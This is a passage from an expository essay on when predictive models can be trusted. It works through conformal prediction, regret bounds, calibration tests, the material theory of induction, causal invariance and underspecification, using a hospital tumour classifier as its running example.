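3. Calculate $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let the threshold $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, let $\hat q$ be infinite.
4. For a new input, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold: $C(X_{n+1})=\{y : s(X_{n+1},y)\le\hat q\}$.

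Suppose the hospital has a second black box, which estimates the diameter of a tumour from an image. A natural score is the absolute error, $|y-f(x)|$. On nine calibration images the errors, in order, are 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.5 and 6.0 millimetres. With $\alpha=0.2$, $k$ is $0.8\times10=8$, so the threshold is the eighth error, 3.5 millimetres. If the estimate for a new image is 14 millimetres, the prediction interval runs from 10.5 to 17.5 millimetres, and the method guarantees 80 per cent coverage.

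For 90 per cent coverage $k$ is 9, and the interval widens to between 8 and 20 millimetres. For 95 per cent $k$ is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method returns every possible diameter. The hospital would need at least 19 calibration images to get a finite interval at 95 per cent coverage, and at least 99 at 99 per cent.

The same steps work for labels. If the tissue classifier reports a probability for each diagnosis, the score can be minus that probability, so that unlikely diagnoses score highest. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a probability of 20 per cent. An image to which the classifier assigns a 97 per cent probability of being cancerous gets the set {cancerous}. An image assigned 60 per cent gets both labels, and a pathologist should look at it.

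### Why the sets contain the truth as often as promised

The proof needs only exchangeability. Since the user chose the score without looking at the calibration cases, the $n$ calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, all $(n+1)!$ possible orderings of them are equally likely. The new score has any given rank in $n!$ of these orderings, so its rank is uniform, with probability $1/(n+1)$ for each place from smallest to largest.

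The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, that is, when its rank among all $n+1$ scores is at most $k$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)=\frac{k}{n+1},\qquad 1-\alpha\;\le\;\frac{k}{n+1}\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the example, the nine errors divide the number line into ten gaps, and the tenth error is equally likely to land in any of them. Eight gaps lie below the eighth smallest error, so the coverage is exactly 80 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if scores can be equal, coverage is still at least $1-\alpha$, though it may exceed that level by more than $1/(n+1)$.

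We can also see from the proof why the rule uses $n+1$ instead of $n$. With ten calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, the rule takes the tenth smallest score, and a new case falls at or below it with probability 10/11, or 91 per cent. Nine tenths of the calibration cases fall at or below the ninth score, but a new case does so with probability only 9/11, or 82 per cent.

Setting cases aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. "Full" conformal prediction uses all the data for both, but it has to retrain the model with the new case included, once for every outcome the case might have. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, and a hospital that has bought a finished model can't do it. The split version only requires the hospital to run the predictor on its own images.

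### What the stated probability refers to

The 80 per cent is an average over all new patients, and coverage can be lower for some kinds of patient than for others. It is therefore not the probability that a tumour estimated at 14 millimetres measures between 10.5 and 17.5. The share of next year's intervals that contain the true size may also differ from 80 per cent.

Marques (2023), in *On the universal distribution of the coverage in split conformal prediction*, explains the second point with a thought experiment. Someone repeats the process many times, each time drawing a new training set, a new calibration set and one new case. In the long run, the intervals contain the true value in at least 80 per cent of the repetitions. A hospital, however, calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on thousands of patients. If its nine calibration images happened to be easy, the threshold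 is too low for all of those patients, and using it on more patients does not correct the error.

For i.i.d. cases with continuous scores, the distribution of the coverage that a hospital will end up with has a simple form. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that a new score is at most $q$. Once the calibration set is fixed, the coverage is $F(\hat q)$. The values $F(S_1),\dots,F(S_n)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $F(\hat q)$ is the $k$-th smallest of them. It is a standard result that this has a Beta distribution:

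$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid \text{calibration set}\big)\sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

The formula includes neither the predictor nor the data distribution. For $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 calibration cases, $k$ is 901 and the coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the range of coverage for the middle 95 per cent of calibration sets.

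| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold score | Coverage in the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 66% to 99.7% |
| 100 | 91 | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Nearly half of all hospitals with 1,000 calibration cases will therefore have coverage slightly below the advertised 90 per cent, and about one in fifty will have less than 88 per cent. A hospital that wants more assurance can use a higher threshold. If it takes the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, it can be 95 per cent confident that its coverage is at least 90 per cent.

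Marques derives the same Beta distribution from Pólya's urn, in which one returns each drawn ball together with another of the same colour. In the nine-image example, the first new interval contains the truth with probability 8/10. If it does, one more score lies below the threshold and the probability for the next interval rises to 9/11; otherwise it falls to 8/11. The urn follows the same rule, and the share of each colour drawn from it converges to a random limit with a Beta distribution. The argument applies to any infinite exchangeable sequence, which by de Finetti's theorem is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

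The result can fail completely for a finite exchangeable list. Suppose the archive holds exactly 1,001 images and the staff draw 1,000 of them at random for calibration. Before the draw, the remaining image has a 90 per cent chance of being covered. After the draw, the remaining image is fixed, so its coverage is either 0 or 100 per cent. This is why Angelopoulos and colleagues switch from exchangeable to i.i.d. data when they discuss coverage for a given calibration set.

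### Valid sets from a useless predictor

The coverage proof holds for any predictor, including a broken one. Suppose the second black box fails and returns a diameter of zero for every image. The scores are then the true diameters of the nine calibration tumours, say 6, 8, 11, 12, 14, 15, 19, 24 and 31 millimetres. The eighth is 24, so the method gives every patient an upper bound of 24 millimetres. This bound has the guaranteed 80 per cent coverage, but it is the same for everyone because it doesn't depend on the images.

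An even less informative method satisfies the guarantee without any data. It returns all possible outcomes with probability 90 per cent and no outcomes otherwise. This gives exactly 90 per cent coverage but no information about any patient.

Validity is therefore different from accuracy. The guarantee applies to the coverage of the sets but not to their size, so users have to look at both. Barber reproduces a simulation by Yaniv Romano and colleagues that compares three scores at a target coverage of 90 per cent. Average coverage was between 91.1 and 91.7 per cent for all three, but the average length was 2.91 for the standard intervals and 1.99 for those based on estimated quantiles, which can be wider on one side or for some inputs.

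The hospital can easily monitor the width of next year's intervals without waiting for any diagnosis, but coverage is harder to monitor. If the new cases come from a different source, the intervals may stay narrow while missing the true value far more often than the stated error rate. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for this, but only when the user knows or can estimate how the cases have changed.

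### Unbounded losses and the Bahadur–Savage theorem

All the intervals for the risk assumed that the loss has a known maximum. In 1956 the statisticians Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a method produces, from $n$ i.i.d. numbers, a set $C$ that contains the mean with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution on the real line that has a finite mean. Then for every such distribution and every number $y$, however far from the mean,

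$$\mathbb{P}(y\in C)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

A set that is likely to contain every number says nothing about the mean, and its expected length is infinite.

The proof uses an event too rare to show up in the sample. Let the distribution $P$ have mean $m$, and take any $y$ larger than $m$. Build a second distribution $P'$ that agrees with $P$ except that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, it yields the very large value $m+(y-m)/\varepsilon$. The mean of $P'$ is $y$, so under $P'$ the set $C$ must contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But $n$ draws from $P'$ include the very large value with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and otherwise they look like draws from $P$. Under $P$, therefore, $C$ must contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha-n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, this probability must be at least $1-\alpha$, and the same argument works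 for values below $m$. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) makes the same point by noting that no method can detect a contamination whose probability is much smaller than $1/n$.

Losses are usually non-negative. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests that assume only this, without requiring an upper limit on the values or a finite variance. Such a test can show that the average loss is *higher* than someone has claimed, because negative losses cannot cancel out the large ones already observed. But the hospital wants to show that the average is low, and the proof just given still rules that out, because it only needs to add a large positive loss, which non-negativity allows. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, likewise concludes from the theorem that non-negative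 variables have no useful upper confidence bound for the mean without further restrictions.

The textbook interval for a mean, the sample average plus or minus about two standard errors, can fail badly. Suppose a system makes an error on one image in 10,000, with a loss of 10,000, and has zero loss on all other images. The true average loss is 1. In a test of 1,000 images, there is a 90 per cent chance that no error occurs. The sample average and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero and misses the true average. A larger sample would eventually fix this for this distribution, but for any sample size there is another distribution, with a rarer error and a larger loss, for which the interval fails just as badly.

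The hospital needs a number, such as a maximum loss or an upper limit on the variance, from a source other than the 1,000 images. Knowing only that the variance is finite does not help, because the contaminated distribution can have a finite variance too.

Conformal prediction is exempt from the theorem because it uses only the order of the scores. If the largest of the nine errors in the tumour example had been 6,000 millimetres instead of 6, their mean would have risen from about 2 to nearly 670, but the threshold for 80 per cent coverage would have stayed at 3.5. The interval therefore does not bound how far off the estimate will be in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. An insurer would need to know the size of those errors unless the policy caps each claim. With a cap, Hoeffding's interval applies to what the insurer pays, but patients' losses beyond the cap still have no bound.

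## The sequential view: guarantees relative to competitors, with no assumption about the data

The sequential view does not assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The outcomes may follow any pattern or none, and an adversary may even choose them to make the forecaster fail. If the cases arrive one at a time and the forecaster learns each true outcome before the next prediction, she can still provably keep her regret small. Regret is the amount by which her total loss exceeds that of the best competitor on a fixed list.

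The mathematician James Hannan proved an early result of this kind in the 1950s, and around 1990 computer scientists such as Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed the methods now in use.

Suppose the hospital runs its tissue classifier next year alongside nine others from rival suppliers. For each of 10,000 images, the staff see ten labels, issue one, and then learn the true diagnosis from a pathologist.

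### The exponential-weights forecaster

An enemy can defeat the obvious rule of following whichever classifier has made the fewest errors so far. Suppose there are two classifiers, A and B, and the staff follow A when the two are tied. The enemy makes A wrong on the first image, B on the second, A on the third, and so on. The staff follow the wrong classifier each time, so they make 10,000 errors while A and B make only 5,000 each.

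The exponential-weights forecaster avoids this by choosing at random which competitor's answer to copy. A competitor $i$ with total loss $L_i$ so far gets the weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. The enemy may know the weights but must fix the true outcome before seeing the random choice.

Let $N$ be the number of competitors, $T$ the number of rounds, $L^*$ the final loss of the best competitor and $M$ the forecaster's expected total loss, with every single loss between 0 and 1. The total weight starts at $N$ and ends no lower than the best competitor's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. In a round where the forecaster's expected loss is $m$, the total weight shrinks at least by the factor $e^{-\eta m+\eta^2/8}$, by the same inequality that gives Hoeffding's bound. Multiplying over all rounds gives

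$$e^{-\eta L^*}\le N e^{-\eta M+\eta^2T/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad M-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the bound becomes

$$M-L^*\le\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

With 10 competitors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 units of loss, or 0.011 per round. If the best of the ten classifiers makes 300 errors, the hospital should expect at most 407. With 1,000 competitors, the bound would rise only to 186, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

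No forecaster can do much better. If the outcomes and all ten competitors' guesses are coin tosses, every forecaster expects 5,000 errors, but the luckiest competitor will on average make about 77 fewer. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption barely weakens this kind of guarantee because, as Srinivas (2025) points out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, regret of this order matches the sampling error that a forecaster would face even with i.i.d. data.

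The guarantee is only relative, however. If all ten classifiers mislabel half the images, the hospital may make more than 5,000 errors without violating the bound. It can also make many errors within the bound if the data change. Suppose the hospital has two classifiers, its own and one that always gives the opposite answer, and the pattern of the labels reverses after the first 10,000 of 20,000 images. Its own classifier makes 300 errors before the change and 9,700 after it. The other makes 9,700 and then 300, so each makes 10,000 in all. At the change, the hospital's classifier leads by 9,400 errors, and the lead then shrinks by less than one error per image on average. The forecaster therefore keeps following it for nearly all of the second half and is wrong on about 97 per cent of those images, yet her regret never exceeds 83.

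She can protect herself by adding competitors that follow one classifier up to some image and the other from then on. She then has 40,000 competitors, counting every possible switch and the two classifiers that never switch. The best of them makes 600 errors, and the regret bound is 326, so she should expect no more than 926 errors instead of about 10,000. But she has to add them to the list before the change happens.

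### Schurz's answer to Hume

Gerhard Schurz uses these theorems to answer Hume. His meta-inductivist records the past success of every available prediction method and weights each method's predictions accordingly. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Thorn and Psillos, 2023) describes the approach as a descendant of the work of Hans Reichenbach, who argued in the 1930s that if any method of prediction succeeds, induction will too.

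Schurz's argument has two steps. First, the regret bound is a mathematical theorem that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so one can recommend meta-induction without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Second, scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, such as clairvoyance, so the meta-inductivist should now favour it. Only the second step relies on past success, and Schurz holds that the first step justifies this reliance, which would avoid the circularity Hume identified.

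Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to meta-induction as well. Averaged over all possible sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, every method, including meta-induction, is wrong half the time. Wolpert accepts the regret bounds, because they compare two methods on the same sequence, whereas his theorems compare each method's average separately. He adds that, under the usual Bayesian theory of decisions, an advantage in a same-sequence comparison is no reason to prefer a method. He also thinks the bounds have little relevance to real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

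The hospital example shows how both results can be true. If one of the ten competitors always answers "cancerous" and another always answers "benign", one of the two is right at least half the time, so the forecaster expects at most 5,107 errors on any sequence. If some competitor makes only 300 errors, she expects at most 407. Her average over all $2^{10{,}000}$ sequences is still exactly 5,000, because doing far better than guessing on a small number of sequences is offset by doing very slightly worse on many others. Wolpert himself lists this pattern as compatible with his theorems.

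Whether she should accept depends on how likely the favourable sequences are. She would make at least 4,593 fewer errors on those sequences and at most 107 more on the others, so on a simple comparison she should accept if she thinks there is more than about a 2.3 per cent chance that some competitor will make at most 300 errors. Most people would accept, but they would be relying on a judgement of probability, which Wolpert says everyone must do.

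Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that treats all long-run frequencies as equally likely, and objects that statistical physics successfully gives equal weight to patterns instead. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, calls this a misreading because meta-induction is not tied to any prior. He seems to be right about that, since the only probabilities in the proof of the regret bound are those of the forecaster's random picks.

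A sceptic can still object to the second step. The bound concerns the total loss over many rounds, and the reversed-labels example shows that the method with the best record can fail on the next 10,000 cases. Schurz has given a reason to rely on the most successful method available, but not a reason to expect it to keep succeeding.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction gives the promised coverage only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced this assumption with feedback. Suppose the hospital wants its tumour-size intervals to miss the true size 10 per cent of the time, so $\alpha=0.1$. Instead of always computing the interval for a 10 per cent error rate, the staff use a working rate $\alpha_t$, which they change after every case:

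$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it contained the truth, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\gamma=0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate from 10 to 9.55 per cent, which makes the next interval wider. A success raises it from 10 to 10.05 per cent, so nine successes cancel one miss.

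If the working rate falls below zero, the method returns every possible size. It then cannot miss, so the rate must rise again. If the rate goes above 1, the method returns an empty set, which is certain to miss, and the rate must fall. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since the updates add up to $\gamma$ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, that difference has a limit too:

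$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the working rate starts at 10 per cent, the number of misses is never more than 181 from its target, whatever the data and however long the hospital continues. Over 10,000 cases, the share of misses is therefore within 1.8 percentage points of the target. Over 1,000 cases the margin is 18 points, which is nearly useless.

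Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of share prices, using a standard financial model that they refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed error rate, coverage over two-year windows strayed far from 90 per cent, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it fell sharply in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage varied no more than it would if each prediction range independently had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. They show results for four of the 12 shares they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

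As with split conformal prediction, useless sets can satisfy the guarantee. A forecaster could reach exactly 90 per cent coverage by repeatedly returning a set of every possible size nine times and then an empty set. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use such sets to argue for a stricter measure. They take the gap in each round between the target and the true probability of coverage given the past, then add up the gaps regardless of sign, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. For the forecaster above, the gap is 10 percentage points in nine rounds and 90 in the tenth, an average of 18. Their method makes the average gap shrink towards zero when the data source changes abruptly a few times, but it assumes that the cases are independent.

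The long-run guarantee implies a useful guarantee for the next patient only if we assume something about her. Srinivas notes that if the next outcome can be anything, a set with guaranteed 90 per cent coverage must include, on average, at least nine tenths of the range of outcomes.

### The price of guaranteed coverage

People rarely know whether their data are i.i.d., so they want a method that performs well on i.i.d. data and still protects them on other data. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when this is possible. They require the share of misses over $T$ predictions to stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence, so a larger $\beta$ is stricter. On i.i.d. data, the coverage gaps of split conformal prediction add up to about $\sqrt T$. A method can meet the requirement and keep that rate for $\beta$ up to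 ½, but for larger $\beta$ the total must grow at least as fast as $T^\beta$.

Even perfect intervals will, by chance, miss too often in some stretches and too rarely in others. At a 10 per cent error rate, the number of misses in 10,000 i.i.d. cases has a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the count much closer to 1,000 than this has to distort its intervals to cancel out chance. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has this problem because its limit of 181 misses above or below the expected count stays the same as $T$ grows, which corresponds to $\beta=1$. Gui and colleagues' method uses ordinary split conformal sets until one more miss or success would break the limit. It then returns either the set of all possible outcomes or the empty set, so even the best available rate relies on occasional uninformative sets.

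Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a stricter rule, under which the misses may never exceed 10 per cent of the cases so far. The first nine sets must then contain every possible outcome. The rule increases the total size of the sets even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Over $T$ cases, the extra size grows like $\log T$ if only the total at a date fixed in advance matters, and like $T^{1/3}$ if the expected total has to stay low at every date.

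Keeping intervals short on arbitrary data is harder still. Srinivas compares a forecaster's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have achieved the target coverage. A forecaster whose intervals are at most a constant factor longer than that one on every sequence must, on some sequences, miss several times as often as the target allows. Unlike with ordinary regret, this protection against adversarial data also leads to extra misses on some i.i.d. sequences.

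All these methods need the outcomes, which a hospital often does not learn. If doctors never take a biopsy from tissue that the classifier labels benign, nobody finds out which of those labels were wrong. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider the extreme case, in which no prediction is checked. In each round their method either issues a prediction set or obtains the true label and issues no prediction. It obtains labels in rounds picked at random, a share $T^{-1/3}$ of all $T$ rounds, or about 460 of 10,000. It uses these labels in a version of exponential weights to choose among possible thresholds for the sets. With ten thresholds and 10,000 rounds, their bound on the regret is about 1,870, compared with 107 for a forecaster who sees every outcome. They also assume that the enemy fixes the whole sequence in advance and cannot react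 to the predictions.

### Calibrated forecasts without knowledge

People often judge probability forecasts by their calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run for any sequence of days.

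The forecaster has to randomise her forecasts. If they follow a fixed rule, an enemy who knows the rule can make it rain whenever she gives rain less than a 50 per cent chance and keep it dry otherwise. Philip Dawid gave an example of this kind in 1985. In Foster and Vohra's theorem, the enemy may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he must choose each day's weather before he sees that day's random draw.

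Foster later found a simpler proof. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 per cent. For each value she keeps a balance, the number of wet days on which she used it minus the number it predicted. The balance at 0 per cent can never be negative, and the one at 100 per cent can never be positive. If some value has a balance of exactly zero, she uses it. Otherwise, two neighbouring values, say 40 and 50 per cent, must have a positive balance at the lower and a negative one at the upper. She picks one of these two at random, with probabilities chosen so that, wet or dry, the expected effects on the two balances nearly offset each other. In the long run her forecasts are calibrated to within roughly the spacing of the values, and she can make the spacing finer over time.

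Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands her subject or that her forecasts are useful. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that, over any finite number of rounds, a very broad class of cleverer tests cannot reliably expose her either. The test may use the forecasts and outcomes in any way, as long as it is fair to experts, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with a high probability, say 95 per cent, whatever those probabilities are. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can randomise her forecasts so that she passes with the same probability on every sequence.

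The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an enemy who chooses the outcomes. If the enemy had to announce the probabilities he would use to choose them, the forecaster could repeat these as her forecasts and pass 95 per cent of the time, because the test passes anyone who knows the true probabilities that often. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that she can do equally well without the announcement if she may randomise her forecasts. The theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, but finding it may take an enormous amount of computation.

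In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end. They assumed that any rejection of a forecaster happens after a finite time and depends only on the outcomes and her predictions up to then.

A tester can try to get around the theorems by relaxing any of their conditions. One way is to demand a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen, and let the verdict depend on those predictions. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg, and later Olszewski and Sandroni, constructed tests of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. These tests have little practical use because they may take arbitrarily long to reject anyone. A tester can also compare two forecasters on the same outcomes. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of them knows the true probabilities, an ignorant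 rival cannot reliably beat her, though he may escape detection by making nearly the same forecasts. Ignorance can also become detectable if the test has to allow for only a restricted set of processes, such as i.i.d. outcomes with an unknown rate.

The hospital can avoid the problem more simply by testing accuracy. Suppose it accepts a classifier only if the classifier mislabels at most 5 per cent of images. This rule would reject even a perfectly informed forecaster if the diagnoses were as random as coin tosses, so it is not fair to experts in Sandroni's sense, and his theorem does not apply to it. A supplier who knows nothing about tissue has practically no chance of passing on 1,000 varied images whose labels he cannot see. The drawback is that the hospital may turn away an expert whose subject is too unpredictable for anyone to do well.

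## The view that trust needs knowledge of the subject or of the model's workings

A classifier that gets 970 of 1,000 varied images right must be responding to something in them that is correlated with cancer. Holders of the fourth view want to know what it is, because they think the classifier's record supports a forecast about new images only if there is reason to believe that whatever produced its success will persist.

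Suppose the hospital's laboratory has been using a darker stain on biopsies that the surgeon found suspicious. A classifier that responds to the dark stain and one that responds to crowded nuclei might each make 30 errors in 1,000 images. If the laboratory starts staining all slides alike, the classifier that relies on the stain becomes useless, while the other remains as accurate as before.

### Norton's material theory of induction

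Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. The two have the same form, yet chemists rely on the first after a few measurements and nobody should rely on the second. The difference comes from chemistry, since samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

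Norton calls the fact that justifies an inference its material postulate. He argues that every induction needs one, and that each such fact is true only in a limited domain. A general rule such as "some A's are B's, so all A's are B's" applies to the melting point of wax as well as that of bismuth. Requiring the A's to be uniform would mean specifying in which respect, which for bismuth requires chemistry. Even for elements, the postulate holds only generally, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points. A later summary in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2025) adds the example of Marie Curie's inference about the crystals of all radium chloride, which also depended on facts about the material.

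The theory's practical advice is to make the risk depend on a specific fact rather than on a rule. Nobody can say how reliable the rule "new cases resemble old ones" is in general, but the hospital can find out whether its laboratory plans to change the stain.

Each material postulate needs support from earlier inductions, which have postulates of their own. Norton thinks tracing these chains is just the ordinary work of giving reasons in science. The chains may end harmlessly in brute facts of experience, but he leaves open whether they do. In his 2021 book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he still grants his critics that there is "something like a regress".

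Part of the trouble is that Norton's theory is ambiguous about what justifies an inference. Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* describes the theory as ending the regress of justification at facts, because facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justification. This fits Norton's remark that a postulate justifies an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it. But Norton also writes that to learn a fact by induction we must already *know* the postulate, and knowledge does need justification. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs this knowledge, because a favourable fact about stains cannot help it decide if nobody there knows that fact.

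Steel (2005), in *The Facts of the Matter*, makes a different objection, that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of inference, not material facts. The hospital's choice of loss function seems to be an example, since no fact about tissue determines how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that machine learning is compatible with the theory, even though engineers apply the same general procedures to tissue, speech and share prices. They point out that a general procedure can take local assumptions as an input, as empirical risk minimisation does with its set of candidate rules. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, likewise argues that machine learning must draw on conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything from data.

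### Relations that survive a change of setting

Causal knowledge gives a more specific reason to expect a relation to last. According to *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), a causal model's predictions generally work as well after someone intervenes as before, while a non-causal model's predictions can be badly wrong.

An invented example shows why an ordinary test can miss this. A hormone makes tumours grow, and growing tumours release a protein into the blood. The hormone level is $X$, tumour growth is $Y=2X+U$ and the protein reading is $Z=Y+V$, all measured as deviations from their averages. $X$, $U$ and $V$ are independent, and each has variance 1 at the first laboratory. A second laboratory uses a cruder protein test, which raises the variance of $V$ to 9. The table gives the average squared error of three predictors, each the best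 of its kind at the first laboratory.

| Predictor of growth | Error at the first laboratory | Error at the second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone only: $2X$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Protein only: $\tfrac56 Z$ | 0.83 | 6.39 |
| Both: $X+\tfrac12 Z$ | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The hormone-only predictor is the least accurate on test cases from the first laboratory, but it is the only one that keeps its accuracy on cases from the second.

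Peters and colleagues turn this invariance into a method for finding causes. Given data from several settings, the analyst takes each set $S$ of variables and tests whether the outcome depends on them in the same way everywhere:

$$P^{e}(Y\mid X_S)=P^{e'}(Y\mid X_S)\quad\text{for all settings } e \text{ and } e'.$$

The true causes pass this test with high probability if the change of setting does not directly affect the outcome. If hormone levels also differed between the two laboratories, only the set containing the hormone alone would pass with enough data.

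The method can reject only relations that change across the available settings. Diagnosis also infers a cause from its effects, since cancer causes the look of the tissue. The hospital's classifier therefore needs to use effects that cancer produces in the same way under every stain and scanner, and can't be restricted to causes of cancer.

Attempts to train neural networks to find relations that hold across settings have had mixed results. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped devise one of the best-known methods, compared several such methods with ordinary training on seven image collections and found that ordinary training, carefully tuned, did about as well on average in new settings. This suggests that a network trained on a few settings often fails to find the relation that also holds in new ones, though it does not refute the argument about causes.

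### Underspecification

Training can also miss a lasting relation even if it fits the data well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data.

When a training procedure is underspecified, two predictors it produces can have different faults, and arbitrary details of the training determine which one the customer gets. This differs from the more familiar problem in which a misleading feature improves the test score. One skin-lesion network, for example, relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Any predictor trained to do well on those images would tend to acquire the same fault.

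Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\Big(\beta-\frac1D\Big)I ,$$

so early data reveal only the difference $\beta-1/D$. The values $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and the values $\beta=1.2$, $D=1$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. In the first case, however, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only 1.5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting program happened to start.

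They found similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained one network design 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. The networks differed much less on other tests. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, for example, the spread was only about twice that on comparable ordinary photographs.

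The medical results support the same conclusion, but less decisively. Ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal images differed more on a camera type absent from their training than on the standard test, and sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap this large ($p=0.007$). Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy within some skin types, but the variation looked systematic for only one type ($p=0.03$), in an analysis that D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory. They also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. The predictors did about equally well on British patients, and their ranking there was only weakly correlated with their ranking on other patients (0.135).

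The hospital's interval is still valid for images from the source it tested. But two classifiers with 30 errors each may behave quite differently on images from a new scanner, and the error count gives no way to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing the required behaviour directly, on separate groups of patients, on data from other equipment, and on deliberately altered images. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which alterations should not change the prediction.

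These networks are small and old by present standards, so the size of the spread in current systems has to be measured anew. In a recent experiment on tissue images, retraining a modest-sized network made little difference to how well it transferred.

### Prediction and accommodation

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a network to recognise breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node tissue. One Dutch hospital supplied ten slides; two were held out for testing, and all the training patches came from the rest. The network then labelled 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

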